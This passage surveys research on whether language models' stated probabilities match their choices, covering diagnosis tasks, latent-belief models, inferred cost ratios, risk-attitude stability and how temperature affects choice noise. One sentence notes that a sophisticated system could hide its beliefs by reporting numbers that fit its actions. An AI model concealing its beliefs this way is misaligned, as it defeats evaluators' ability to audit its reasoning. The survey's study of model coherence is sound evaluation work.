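The penalty reproduces the observed choices if its slope at $q(p)$ is $\Delta(p)$. Suppose the model offers support with probability 0.39 at a belief of 0.05, 0.52 at 0.10 and 0.91 at 0.30. Under the adviser's costs, the advantage of support at those beliefs is −45, 10 and 230. These slopes rise with $q$, so the penalty is convex, as the definition requires. If the probability of support had fallen as the belief rose, the slopes would have fallen as $q$ rose, and no convex penalty would have fitted these costs. For more than two actions, a theorem by R. Tyrrell Rockafellar guarantees a suitable penalty, though it may not be strictly convex.

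This chooser reproduces how often the model takes each action at each belief. The first condition extends the match to the outcomes. If the action carries no extra information, then

$$\Pr(B,\theta,a)=\Pr(B,\theta)\,q_a(B),$$

and the right-hand side is what the constructed chooser produces. No further test on the same data could therefore find a violation without assuming something about the utilities.

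Passing these tests is still weak evidence, and Yamin and colleagues describe it as "closer to failing to falsify the belief report" than to confirming it. A model that reports random numbers and acts at random passes the first test. A model that defers on every case also passes the first test, and it passes the weak form of the second because its choices never move in the wrong direction. A sophisticated system could also hide its beliefs by reporting numbers that fit its actions.

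Both tests also fail to detect errors of scale. If a model reported the square of each of its beliefs, giving 0.09 instead of 0.30, the reports would still separate and rank the cases in the same way, so the results of both tests would not change. A tester has to specify some payoffs to find out whether 0.30 is the right number, not just whether it is rightly larger than 0.20.

### Results for four diagnosis tasks

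Yamin and colleagues applied the tests to four diagnosis tasks. Two used real records, for structural heart disease and diabetes. The other two used probability models that a pediatric specialist had built for fever and colic in crying infants. They tested GPT-5 at high and minimal reasoning effort, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on 200 cases per task, with five repetitions. In the decision prompt, which mentioned no costs, they asked the model whether it could make a decision and which diagnosis it would give if it had to. They counted a "no" to the first question as deferring.

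All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first test, which requires that the action give no information about the outcome once the belief is known. The researchers estimated this information as conditional mutual information, which is zero when the condition holds, and every confidence interval lay above zero.

To see how much this mattered, they trained one program to predict the patient's true condition from the stated belief and another to predict it from the belief and the action. The table shows how much adding the action reduced the squared prediction error, and the average signed margin from the second test.

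| Model | Error reduction from adding the action | Average signed margin |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 4.9% | 0.063 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | 0.112 |
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 6.2% | 0.052 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 0.074 |

The gaps are small on average for the stronger models, but they vary a lot between tasks. On heart disease, the action reduced the error by 22% for DeepSeek R1 and 10% for GPT-5 at high effort. In half of the 16 combinations, the action gave no clear improvement, despite the failed test. In those cases, the extra information is either tiny or partly a product of the estimation method.

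Poor calibration doesn't explain the failures. Yamin and colleagues recalibrated the stated beliefs with a rising step function and repeated the test, and the estimated dependence went up in 15 of the 16 combinations. This isn't surprising, because a rising function can't add information to the reports, and a step function removes some by merging nearby beliefs into one value.

Noise is a more plausible partial explanation. When the researchers repeated the belief prompt, the answers for the same patient had a standard deviation of about 0.10. A failure therefore means that the reported number doesn't fully summarize what the model used, but averaging several reports would probably recover some of what is missing.

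The models did better on the second test. Nine combinations had a margin clearly above zero, and six had margins compatible with zero, including all four for diabetes. Only Llama 4 Scout on fever violated the condition, with a margin of −0.011. The two tests also ranked the models differently. Llama's actions revealed the most beyond its stated beliefs, but its average margin was higher than GPT-5's at either effort level.

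A belief that guides decisions should also stay about the same when the tester asks for it differently. Yamin and colleagues told the models that their probabilities would be scored by squared error, a rule that rewards honest reports. With this instruction, the answers from GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 changed about as much as they did between repeated runs, but Llama's changed by 0.22, more than twice its variation between runs.

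### Obeying the probability axioms is a separate matter

Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the stated probabilities fitted together. The chance that a patient has diabetes should equal the average of the chances for each weight category she might be in, weighted by how likely each category is:

$$P(\theta\mid x)=\sum_j P(\theta\mid x, z\in B_j)\,P(z\in B_j\mid x),$$

where $z$ is the unrevealed fact and the sets $B_j$ cover its possible values. They asked for each quantity separately and measured the mismatch. The language models mostly missed by much more than a statistical model trained on the true probabilities, and no model was consistently the best, so good results on the decision tests did not predict good results here.

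A model can have one kind of coherence without the other because the decision tests use one number per case and never compare answers to related questions. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) measured the second kind, consistency across related questions, for Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. They asked it about 160 items, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applied. The sum of its probabilities for a statement and the statement's negation differed from 1 by 0.064 on average, about five times what its variation between repeated calls would produce. Its probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 instead of 1.

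If a user always asks about the same label in the same words, an inflation like this may leave the ranking of cases intact, and then neither decision test would detect it. The inflation matters once the wording varies. Li and colleagues found that, judging by the probabilities for the first word of its answers, Qwen3.8-27B gave both a statement and its negation a probability below one half in 196 of 480 pairs. A program that accepts only statements with a probability above one half would have rejected both.

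### One hidden belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder account for noise in the model's answers. They suppose that each case has a hidden degree of belief $z$, which every answer reflects imperfectly, rather than treating one reported number as the belief. They then measure how well $z$ alone predicts all the model's answers about the case.

They put 16 prompts to nine models for each of 500 cases in each of the three domains described earlier (kidney disease, the werewolf game and social science experiments), sampling at temperature 1. One prompt asked for a probability, and two asked for a choice among five levels of likelihood. The other 13 asked for yes/no decisions. One of these gave no rule for deciding. The remaining 12 presented four thresholds in three ways. For a threshold of 10%, for example, the model had to:

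- screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 10%;
- screen the patient or not, given that a missed case costs nine times as much as a needless screening;
- accept or decline a bet that gains 9 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise.

The stated probability follows a bell-like distribution between 0 and 1 with mean $z$. Each decision $j$ follows the curve used to fit the thresholds in the previous section, with its own intercept $\alpha_j and a slope $\beta_j$ that must be positive. For example, with an intercept of 4.6 and a slope of 2, the model acts with probability 0.22 at a belief of 0.05, 0.50 at 0.091 and 0.95 at 0.30.

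The answers are independent once $z$ is fixed. After fitting the curves on one set of cases, an observer can therefore infer the hidden belief in a new case from any group $O$ of its answers:

$$P(z\mid a_O)\ \propto\ P(z)\prod_{k\in O}\Pr(a_k\mid z).$$

If a model states a probability of 0.06 but accepts a bet that gains 9 points, accepting the bet raises the observer's estimate of the model's belief. The observer then uses that estimate to predict answers outside the group used to make it. A model whose answers came from unrelated habits would be hard to predict in this way.

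The test can rule out some sets of answers only because it requires every curve to rise with $z$. Without any restriction, a single number could encode all 16 answers in its digits, so the hidden belief could explain any set of answers. Wilder makes the general case for this kind of restriction in *Do LLMs have beliefs*, arguing that some normative standard is unavoidable because sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences can rationalise any behaviour.

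Smolin and Wilder predicted the decisions from the three likelihood reports, and the reports from the decisions. They scored the predictions by concordance, the proportion of pairs of cases ranked in the right order (guessing scores 0.5). The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained 60% to 90% of the variation in their answers. Scores broadly rose with general capability, and weaker models scored much lower. The weaker models acted more often as the inferred belief increased, but the rise was slow and erratic. The strongest models hardly ever acted below the threshold and almost always acted above it.

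These scores understate how coherent a model is on average, because each answer was sampled once at temperature 1, after its own reasoning text. But ordering the cases correctly is not very demanding. Patients differ widely in age and medical history, so a crude sense of who looks ill would rank many pairs correctly.

A harder test is to predict kinds of decision that the observer has never seen. Smolin and Wilder fitted shared curves to two of the three framings and predicted the third, then did the same with the three domains. For the strongest models, the predictions still explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variation when both the framing and the domain were new. For the weaker models, the predictions became much worse. Adding a second hidden number or letting the curves bend freely didn't noticeably improve the predictions for any model, so the data provide no evidence for more than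 a single belief.

The earlier tests leave open the question of scale, which the fitted thresholds address. Smolin and Wilder plot thresholds for three models. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the instructed values in all three framings, followed by Qwen3 32B and then Gemma 3 4B. Less capable models often needed a stronger belief to accept a bet than to take the equivalent action in another framing. This could be risk aversion, since a bet makes the possible loss explicit. Still, in every framing, the less capable models acted more often as the hidden belief rose. They seem to have something like a degree of belief, but to convert it into numbers and actions on a different scale each time.

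Smolin and Wilder measured how much is lost by asking a model for a probability only once. They compared predictions based on a single stated probability with predictions based on all the other answers about a case. For the best models, the single probability kept over 90% of the predictive performance above chance. For example, if the other answers gave a concordance of 0.90, the single probability would give at least 0.86. It was a much poorer substitute for weak models, so a tester who relies on one report from such a model will attribute errors in the report to the model's decisions.

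Smolin and Wilder also repeated the test of whether actions reveal more than beliefs, this time conditioning on the inferred belief. They measured the average dependence between decision and outcome as a share of how common the outcome was, and for highly capable models it came to less than 5%. The models are newer than those in the diagnosis tasks, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. But an inferred belief that pools 16 answers contains much less sampling noise than one report, which fits the idea that noise caused part of the earlier failures. (The 16 answers include the decision under test, and this could distort the estimate slightly.)

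### Inferring the costs from the choices

If choices do follow beliefs, a tester can work backwards to what the model values. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, did this for the same four diagnosis tasks and four model settings. They gave each possible mistake an unknown cost, so that at a belief of $p$ the expected losses are

$$L(\text{diagnose})=(1-p)\,c_{FP},\qquad L(\text{rule out})=p\,c_{FN},\qquad L(\text{defer})=c_D .$$

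They then assumed that the model picks action $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{-L(a)/\eta}$, where $\eta$ is the amount of noise, and found the losses that make the observed choices most likely.

Only the ratios of the costs can be estimated from the choices, because doubling every cost and the noise does not change the choice probabilities. The ratios can be worked out from the beliefs at which the choices switch. If a model is equally likely to diagnose and to rule out at a belief of 0.20, then $0.8\,c_{FP}=0.2\,c_{FN}$, and it treats a missed illness as four times as bad as a false alarm. If the cost of deferring is 0.3 times that of a false alarm, the model should rule out the disease below 0.075, diagnose it above 0.70 and defer in between.

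The next table shows the share of decisions that were optimal under three sets of costs: the costs the model stated when asked about the task in general, the costs inferred from its choices, and the costs inferred from its choices when the prompt included the probability it had given earlier.

| Model | Costs it named | Inferred costs | Inferred costs, with its probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
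| GPT-5, high effort | 58% | 75% | 100% |
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 24% | 82% | 87% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 73% | 95% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% | 85% |

The models described their priorities badly, exaggerating how much worse they treated a missed illness than a false alarm. Asking about a specific patient instead of the task in general barely helped, and match rates were still between 28% and 60%. The comparison somewhat favours the inferred costs, because Yamin and colleagues fitted them to the same decisions they then scored. A high match rate can also mean very little, because several models deferred on almost every case in some tasks, and a deferral cost near zero accounts for that perfectly. This may be why GPT-5 at minimal effort matched its inferred costs on 98.6% of the diabetes cases and its stated costs on none.

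Noise in the stated beliefs hardly affected the inferred ratios. When the researchers added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the beliefs, the typical ratio for the ordinary decision prompt changed by no more than 2.5%. Replacing single reports with the average of five changed it by less than 2%. Noisy beliefs flatten the choice curve but barely move the point where the choices switch, so sampling noise affects the inferred ratios less than it affects the test of whether actions reveal more than beliefs.

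The jump to 100% for GPT-5 at high effort suggests that it can apply a threshold almost perfectly once it is given a probability. But putting a probability in the prompt affected more than the models' beliefs. They also deferred less, and their inferred costs changed as if deferring had become more costly. When Yamin and colleagues supplied the true probability, they predicted how much each model would gain from better beliefs if its costs stayed fixed. These predictions had a slightly negative correlation with the actual gains (−0.26). Allowing the costs to change as well raised the correlation to 0.75. An inferred cost ratio therefore describes a model under one kind of prompt, and a tester shouldn't assume it holds under another.

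Attempts to infer a model's utilities have also had problems outside medicine. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models how much a person would pay for various items. The difference between two such prices should equal the payment that would make the person indifferent to swapping the items, but no single utility function could reproduce the answers faithfully. Pairwise choices look more orderly. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to some of a model's pairwise choices and predicted the others with 94% accuracy on average across seven models. But the paper also reports a gap between those utilities and how the models behave, so a utility that predicts one kind of answer well may not drive the model's behavior elsewhere.

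### Whether risk attitudes stay stable

Inferred preferences are useful only if they persist across runs. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, gave six models three tasks: flying a drone through hidden winds, sorting emergency patients by urgency, and dividing money between investments. They ran each task under low-, moderate- and high-risk conditions, 30 times per condition, with the model's memory cleared. The model rated the danger from 0 to 100, and the researchers graded its decisions from cautious to aggressive on a five-point scale.

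The spread of the ratings was measured as a percentage of their average. Among runs with similar ratings, the consistency of decisions was measured as the share that fell in the most common category.

| Model | Spread of danger ratings | Decisions in the most common category |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.2% | 99.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.0% | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 87.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7.0% | 88.0% |
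| Grok 4 | 16.1% | 80.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | 20.2% | 96.3% |

Qwen3-Max and Grok 4 differed in where their decision noise came from. Qwen3-Max's ratings varied widely, mostly in the drone task, but it nearly always made the same decision at a given rating, so its noise was in the belief. Grok 4's ratings and decisions were both noisy, and when sorting patients it chose the most common category only 66% of the time. Counting how often each model changed its action would not reveal this difference.

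The evidence that these attitudes carry over from task to task is weaker. Sun and colleagues fitted a curve relating each model's ratings to its decisions and used the area under the curve to measure boldness. Five of the six models ranked in the same order in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. With Grok 4 included, the drone ranking correlated only weakly with the others, and not to a statistically significant degree. Excluding it after seeing the results makes the agreement look better than it is. The models' ranking by how sharply their decisions responded to their ratings was not even roughly stable across tasks. The models also gave their drone ratings after the flight, so they may have judged the danger partly by how they had flown.

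On simple gambles with stated odds, most of the newest models vary very little from run to run. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, offered models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount from 5 to 15 tokens, repeating each choice 50 times at temperature 1. They estimated the sure amount that each model valued as highly as the gamble. Across repeated runs, this had a standard deviation of 0.002 tokens for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 0.030 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.034 for Grok 4.6 and 0.312 for Claude Opus 5. (The paper's text describes Opus 5 as the most stable of the four, but on this measure it is the least.)

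Changes in presentation affected Opus 5 far more than sampling did. Its valuation changed by 1.46 tokens depending on whether the sure amounts appeared together or one at a time, nearly five times its variation between runs. More repetitions would not remove this difference. The same change in presentation did not affect the other three models.

Newer models also tend to value the gamble at close to its expected value. The figure rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which is about what a risk-neutral chooser would score if it took the sure 10 tokens in a tie. Mikaelson and colleagues attribute both this and the greater stability to models calculating expected values. If that is right, a tester who uses simple numerical gambles with most current models can assume linear utility and go back to counting departures from the best response.

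The assumption may not hold for ordinary advice. Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026), in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, measured the risk preferences of 54 models using lotteries, psychological questionnaires and replies to human-written dilemmas, such as whether to retrain for a new career. The questionnaire scores predicted how risky a model's replies were, but the lottery scores did not. An evaluator who wants to know what a model values when it advises a struggling student should therefore infer this from its decisions about students.

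## Measuring sensitivity to expected utility as temperature changes

When Yamin and colleagues inferred costs from a model's diagnoses, they also had to estimate how noisy its choices were. Helzner makes the noise the main quantity. He writes the probability of choosing option $r$ from a menu as

$$P(r)=\frac{e^{\alpha\,EU(r)}}{\sum_j e^{\alpha\,EU(j)}}$$

and calls $\alpha$ the chooser's sensitivity to expected utility. A chooser with $\alpha=0$ picks at random from the menu. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, the chooser always takes the option with the highest expected utility. In between, the odds depend only on $\alpha$ and the gap in expected utility:

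$$\ln\frac{P(r)}{P(s)}=\alpha\,\big[EU(r)-EU(s)\big].$$

Utility has no natural unit, so Helzner gives the worst consequence a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. In the student's case, the losses of 0, 100 and 1,000 become utilities of 1, 0.9 and 0. At a belief of 0.30, offering support has an expected utility of 0.93 and holding back has 0.70, a gap of 0.23. A model with $\alpha=10$ would offer support in 91% of runs, and one with $\alpha=2$ in 61%.

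The share of choices that go to the best option always rises with $\alpha$, but a particular mistake can become more common before it becomes rarer. If three options are worth 1, 0.9 and 0, the model picks the second-best 33% of the time at $\alpha=0$, 38% at $\alpha=5$ and under 1% at $\alpha=50$. A tester should therefore measure how often the model picks the best option rather than how often it makes a particular mistake.

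If the model made its choice in a single token and each option's logit rose in proportion to its expected utility, $\alpha$ would be inversely proportional to temperature, so doubling the temperature would halve $\alpha$.

### What the choices can pin down

Helzner's method infers the model's beliefs, utilities and $\alpha$ together from its choices, rather than eliciting beliefs separately, and it can't separate beliefs from utilities. For example, a 0.6 chance of a partial success worth 0.5 and a 0.5 chance of one worth 0.6 both add 0.30 to an option's expected utility, so they predict the same choices.

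Once the expected utilities are fixed, a single choice frequency determines $\alpha$. If a model picks the better of two options 90% of the time and their expected utilities differ by 0.02, then $\alpha=\ln(9)/0.02$, or about 110. Helzner tested the method on simulated choosers whose true parameters he knew. It recovered $\alpha$ well but estimated beliefs and utilities less precisely. Doubling the number of choices from 25 to 50 cut the typical error in $\alpha$ by 27%, but replacing half of the 50 choices with gambles at stated odds brought no detectable gain.

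The level of $\alpha$ depends on assumptions as well as data. Choices determine only the product of $\alpha$ and the gap, just as they determined only the ratios of the inferred costs. To separate the two, the analyst relies on a prior, the range of values treated as plausible before seeing the choices. The prior matters a lot in Helzner's experiment with language models because his belief model is flexible enough to fit almost any pattern of beliefs across the 30 items.

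Helzner says that $\alpha$ is not an absolute score of rationality. It depends partly on the range of consequences. Suppose a task has prizes from 0 to 3 dollars, and the tester adds a prize of 30 dollars. If utility is linear in money, the expected-utility gaps between the old gambles shrink to a tenth of their size, so a chooser who treats those gambles exactly as before now has an $\alpha$ ten times as high. A high $\alpha$ also doesn't imply good judgement, since a chooser can reliably follow terrible beliefs. Comparing $\alpha$ between temperatures is safer, provided the items and the prior stay the same.

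### GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at five temperatures

Helzner ran two tasks. In one, the model picked which of two to four insurance claims to send for investigation. The possible outcomes were that neither, one or both of two investigators agreed the claim deserved investigation. In the other, the model picked one of two to four gambles on draws from urns, with prizes from 0 to 3 dollars. The contents of some urns were partly unknown, as in Daniel Ellsberg's experiment. Each task used 30 items, combined into about 100 menus. The model saw each menu in three orders, so it made about 300 choices at each of five temperatures. Before choosing, it wrote an assessment of every item, and Helzner's software converted the assessments into numbers and used them to infer the model's beliefs.

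| Model and task | Change in $\alpha$ per unit of temperature | 90% interval | Probability that $\alpha$ falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, insurance | −24.6 | −52.4 to −6.7 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o, urns | −38.4 | −72.1 to −10.0 | 0.98 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, insurance | −2.9 | −42.9 to 30.8 | 0.56 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, urns | −15.0 | −52.2 to 19.6 | 0.77 |

GPT-4o's estimated sensitivity on the urns was 110, 107, 100, 84 and 52 at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7, 1 and 1.5. With an expected-utility gap of 0.02 between the options, these estimates imply that it would choose the better one 90% of the time at temperature 0 and 74% at 1.5. That gap is worth 6 cents if utility is linear in money, so the expected loss per choice rises from about 0.6 cents to 1.6 cents. With a gap of 0.10, it would choose the better option over 99% of the time at both temperatures. On these estimates, a higher temperature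 mostly affects choices between options of nearly equal value.

Claude's estimates moved up and down with no detectable trend, but this is only weak evidence that temperature has no effect on Claude's sensitivity to expected utility. Helzner calculated that the insurance test could reliably detect only a slope of about 36 or steeper, so it could have missed one as steep as GPT-4o's, which was 25 on the same task. Comparing the two models directly on insurance gives a probability of 0.82 that GPT-4o's slope is steeper, which is only suggestive.

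GPT-4o's results also don't fit the inverse rule. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 0.7 should have cut $\alpha$ by more than half, but the estimate fell by only 7%. At temperature zero, $\alpha$ should have been enormous, but the estimate was 110. The prior accounts for some of this, since it put about 95% of its weight below 124. But $\alpha$ also absorbs any consistent habit the fitted expected utilities don't capture, such as picking a different gamble when the order of the menu changes, so a low $\alpha$ can reflect systematic incoherence as well as decision noise. Varying the temperature is one way to see how much is noise, but the split is rough here because temperature also changed the written assessments. GPT-4o may have assessed the items less accurately as well as chosen among them less consistently.

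Both models date from 2024, so the experiment is more useful as a demonstration of the method than as evidence about current systems. Users cannot set the temperature on the strongest current models from either company, so the same sweep cannot be run on them.

### Temperature sweeps on newer models

In the most informative recent temperature sweep, Foster had three open-weight models play a version of matching pennies. One player, Row, chooses Top or Bottom, and the other, Column, chooses Left or Right. Row earns $k$ times a base prize if the result is Top and Left, where $k$ is 2, 4 or 8, and at most twice the base prize otherwise. Top is Row's best response whenever Row thinks Column will choose Left with probability above $1/k$. Foster wrote 216 versions of the prompt, varying the payoffs, the role, the letters naming the actions and their order. He ran each version 40 times at each temperature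 and had the models answer immediately.

| Model | Temperature | Runs choosing the version's less common action | Versions with at least 95% of runs on one action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.25 | 9.3% | 122 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 1.25 | 31.4% | 2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.25 | 1.5% | 201 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.5 | 6.9% | 152 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 0.25 | 18.4% | 75 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 1 | 36.1% | 0 |

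Noise rose with temperature in all three models, but it varied more between models than between temperatures. Gemma at temperature 1.5 was less noisy than either of the other models at 0.25.

Raising the temperature did little to change the models' habits. Gemma chose whichever action came first in the prompt 79% of the time at its lowest temperature and 78% at its highest. Such habits can look like noise when a tester pools prompts that list the actions in different orders. With $k=4$, a base prize of 100 dollars and a temperature of 1, Gemma as Row chose Top in every run that listed Top first and in no run that listed it second, which made its overall share exactly 50%. A tester who fitted $\alpha$ to the pooled choices would get zero, the value for uniformly random choice, even though Gemma made the same choice in every run of each prompt.

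Temperature also has a practical upper limit. Only 85% of Qwen's replies were valid at a temperature of 1.5, and only 87% of Gemma's were valid at 2. Foster dropped any temperature at which fewer than 95% of replies were valid, which seems wise because the remaining valid replies at higher temperatures may not be typical.

Reasoning made choices steadier than a low temperature did. At $k=8$, Qwen as Row chose Top in 77% of immediate answers at a temperature of 0.25, and in 99% of answers at a temperature of 1 when it reasoned first. Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Foster tested only with reasoning, chose Top in 95% to 99% of runs. But when $k$ was 2 and the payoffs favoured neither action, all six models chose the first-listed action almost every time.

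Comparable temperature sweeps of recent models are hard to find for gambles with stated odds. Fish and colleagues used models released between January 2025 and July 2026, but generally ran each at its default temperature and repeated most questions ten times. How $\alpha$ changes with temperature when current models make risky choices therefore seems to be an open question.

Experiments that varied temperature suggest that it rarely reorders simpler preferences. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B compared 15 countries on six traits. Its rankings at temperatures from 0 to 0.8 had an average correlation of at least 0.976 with those at 1. Changing the temperature had a significant effect in at most 10% of the tests, whereas changing the context of the request had one in 37%. *Utility Engineering* (2025) had earlier tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini and found correlations above 0.99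 between utilities fitted at different temperatures.

Changing the temperature can shift a model's average choices even when its ranking of the options stays the same. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) describes a simulated shopping experiment in which raising the temperature above 1 made the brands' market shares more equal. More runs would not remove that bias, because they would only measure the shifted shares more precisely.

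### Quantal-response estimates from games

Economists have long fitted a number like $\alpha$ to people's choices in games. In a quantal-response model, a player chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda U}$, where $U$ is the action's expected payoff given what the player expects the opponent to do. Analysts usually leave the payoffs in their original units, so if every prize doubles and players behave the same way, the fitted $\lambda$ halves.

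*Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response* (2026), an early application, had GPT-4o mini guess which of two boxes a coloured ball came from, in 400 scenarios with 20 runs each. The fitted $\lambda$ was close to infinite at temperature 0, 13.25 at 0.5 and 8.93 at 1. The fitted curve implies that when the evidence gave one box a 60% chance, the model chose that box 79% of the time at temperature 0.5 and 71% at 1. $\lambda$ fell as temperature rose, as the inverse rule predicts, but halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raised $\lambda$ by only about half instead of doubling it.

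More recent estimates show how easily $\lambda$ can mislead. Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026), in *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, tested four open-weight models on 144 two-player games with payoffs from 1 to 4. They estimated $\lambda$ on the assumption that each player expects the opponent to choose at random:

| Chooser | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 2.04 |
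| Qwen2.5 72B Instruct | 1.92 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 1.89 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 |
| People | 0.91 |

GPT-OSS-120B, the only reasoning model of the four, has a low $\lambda$ that makes it look about as noisy as people. This probably reflects a wrong assumption about its beliefs more than carelessness in acting on them. Ferraz and colleagues used greedy decoding throughout, so almost none of the models' variation came from sampling. GPT-OSS also chose the action that game theory recommends more reliably than the other three. Its choices looked more like those of a player who expects the opponent to think about the payoffs, so they departed from the best response to a random opponent.

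In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) fitted $\lambda$ to a bluffing game played at temperature 1 and got values from 0.53 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.11 for GPT-4o mini. A fixed bluffing rate for each model predicted new choices at least as well as the fitted $\lambda$. A model that bluffs 60% of the time regardless of the payoffs can still get a positive $\lambda$ if bluffing has the higher expected payoff, so a positive $\lambda$ alone is poor evidence that expected payoffs drive the choice.

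Their paper also corrects their earlier release, which reported a $\lambda$ for Kimi K2. The model used up its token allowance on hidden reasoning and returned no answer for 1,274 of 1,280 moves. The software silently filled in a default move each time, so the published estimate described that default. Testers should record missing answers as missing and check how many there are before fitting anything.

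A single number also can't distinguish misjudging close calls from occasionally answering without regard to the payoffs. Suppose a model has an $\alpha$ of 100 but picks one of two options at random in 4% of runs. At a gap of 0.10 it errs 2% of the time, so a tester who ignored the random picks would estimate an $\alpha$ of 39. At a gap of 0.02 the estimate would be 93. Estimating $\alpha$ separately for small and large gaps is an easy way to notice the problem. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) goes further and estimates random lapses, short-sighted planning and a tendency to repeat past actions alongside decision precision. In three games about shared resources, its fuller model predicted new choices better than versions that assumed optimal planning or left out some of these factors.

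### Whether the noise resembles human noise

People's choices usually vary more than models' do. Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025), in *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, had models play the seller in an auction, setting a minimum price in each of 60 rounds. The standard deviation of prices was 23.2 for people, compared with 11.7 for GPT-4o, 8.4 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 7.6 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Changing the temperature between 0 and 1 made little difference. These figures pool 40 participants, so some of the human spread comes from stable differences between people rather than inconsistency within each person. Giving each simulated seller a different age, gender and field of study did not produce the same diversity.

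Estimates of choice consistency separate the two sources better, and for some models they support the same conclusion. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with 360 people. In a card game where players had to learn which decks paid best, all five models chose the deck with the highest learned value more consistently than people did. In a second game, players saw ten red and blue boxes and bet on the colour of the one hiding a coin. o4-mini and DeepSeek R1 were again more consistent than people, but GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were not. People picked the less likely colour more often when the split was 6 to 4 than when it was more uneven, much as a chooser with a moderate $\alpha$ would, whereas the models almost never picked it at any split. All five models are now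 old, and newer reasoning models may well be even more consistent.

People and models also differ when asked to choose at random. Foster told models to choose one letter with a stated probability, such as one third, and otherwise choose the other. People tend to match such probabilities. Gemma, answering immediately, chose the likelier letter in all 23,040 replies where the two probabilities were unequal, at temperatures up to 1.5. Qwen came closer to the stated probabilities as the temperature rose from 0.25 to 1, but its average error was still 9 percentage points.

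People and models can make errors at similar average rates for different reasons. In the games that Ferraz and colleagues used, people chose the recommended action less often as the games became more complex, and the three models without reasoning showed almost the same decline. Under greedy decoding, the models' errors can't come from random sampling, whereas some of people's errors are probably random. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion about consumer choice. Models reproduced some of the effects that context has on people, but their sensitivity to price was stable, unlike people's.

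Researchers who use a model to simulate people can raise the temperature until its answers vary about as much as people's do. In simulated business experiments, *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) found that higher temperatures brought the distribution of answers closer to the human one. But raising the temperature flattens every token distribution by the same rule, while people have different preferences and make more mistakes when options are close in value. Researchers who match the overall spread should still check whether the model errs on the same problems as people do.

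## Testing the preference axioms with repeated choices

Helzner's sensitivity estimate assumes that a model's choices follow some utility function. The preference axioms can test this assumption, but they describe a chooser who always gives the same answer, whereas a language model's answer is one random draw. *LLM Prompt Consistency*, from the documentation for the choice-analysis package prefgraph, gives the example of a model that recommends the programming library requests over its rival httpx in 80% of runs. Two runs of the same question will disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, and ten runs will include at least one disagreement 89% of the time. A test that assumes fixed answers would count these disagreements as violations, even though the preference never changed.

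The remedy for sampling noise is to ask the same question many times, estimate how often the model picks each option, and test those frequencies against the axioms. If the answer is a single token and the service returns token probabilities, one query is enough. prefgraph also recommends a run at temperature zero, on the grounds that any violations that disappear at that setting came from sampling. This works for one-token answers, but if a model reasons before answering, its temperature-zero answer may differ from the one it gives most often when sampled.

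### What each axiom requires of choice frequencies

For transitivity, the usual requirement is that majority choices form a ranking. Independence needs more care. Suppose a tester replaces lotteries L and M with two-stage lotteries that give L or M with probability $\alpha$ and a third lottery N otherwise. The common part cancels:

$$EU(\alpha L+(1-\alpha)N)-EU(\alpha M+(1-\alpha)N)=\alpha\,[EU(L)-EU(M)].$$

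Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery preserves which one is better but makes a noisy model choose it less often. Suppose a model chooses by a softmax over expected utility and takes L over M 80% of the time. If each is mixed with the third lottery, with weight $\alpha = 0.67$ on L or M, the model will take the mixture containing L only 72% of the time. A tester who required equal frequencies would call this a violation, and one who compared a single answer to each question would see a reversal 37% of the time. The right check is whether the model chooses the L option more than half the time in both questions.

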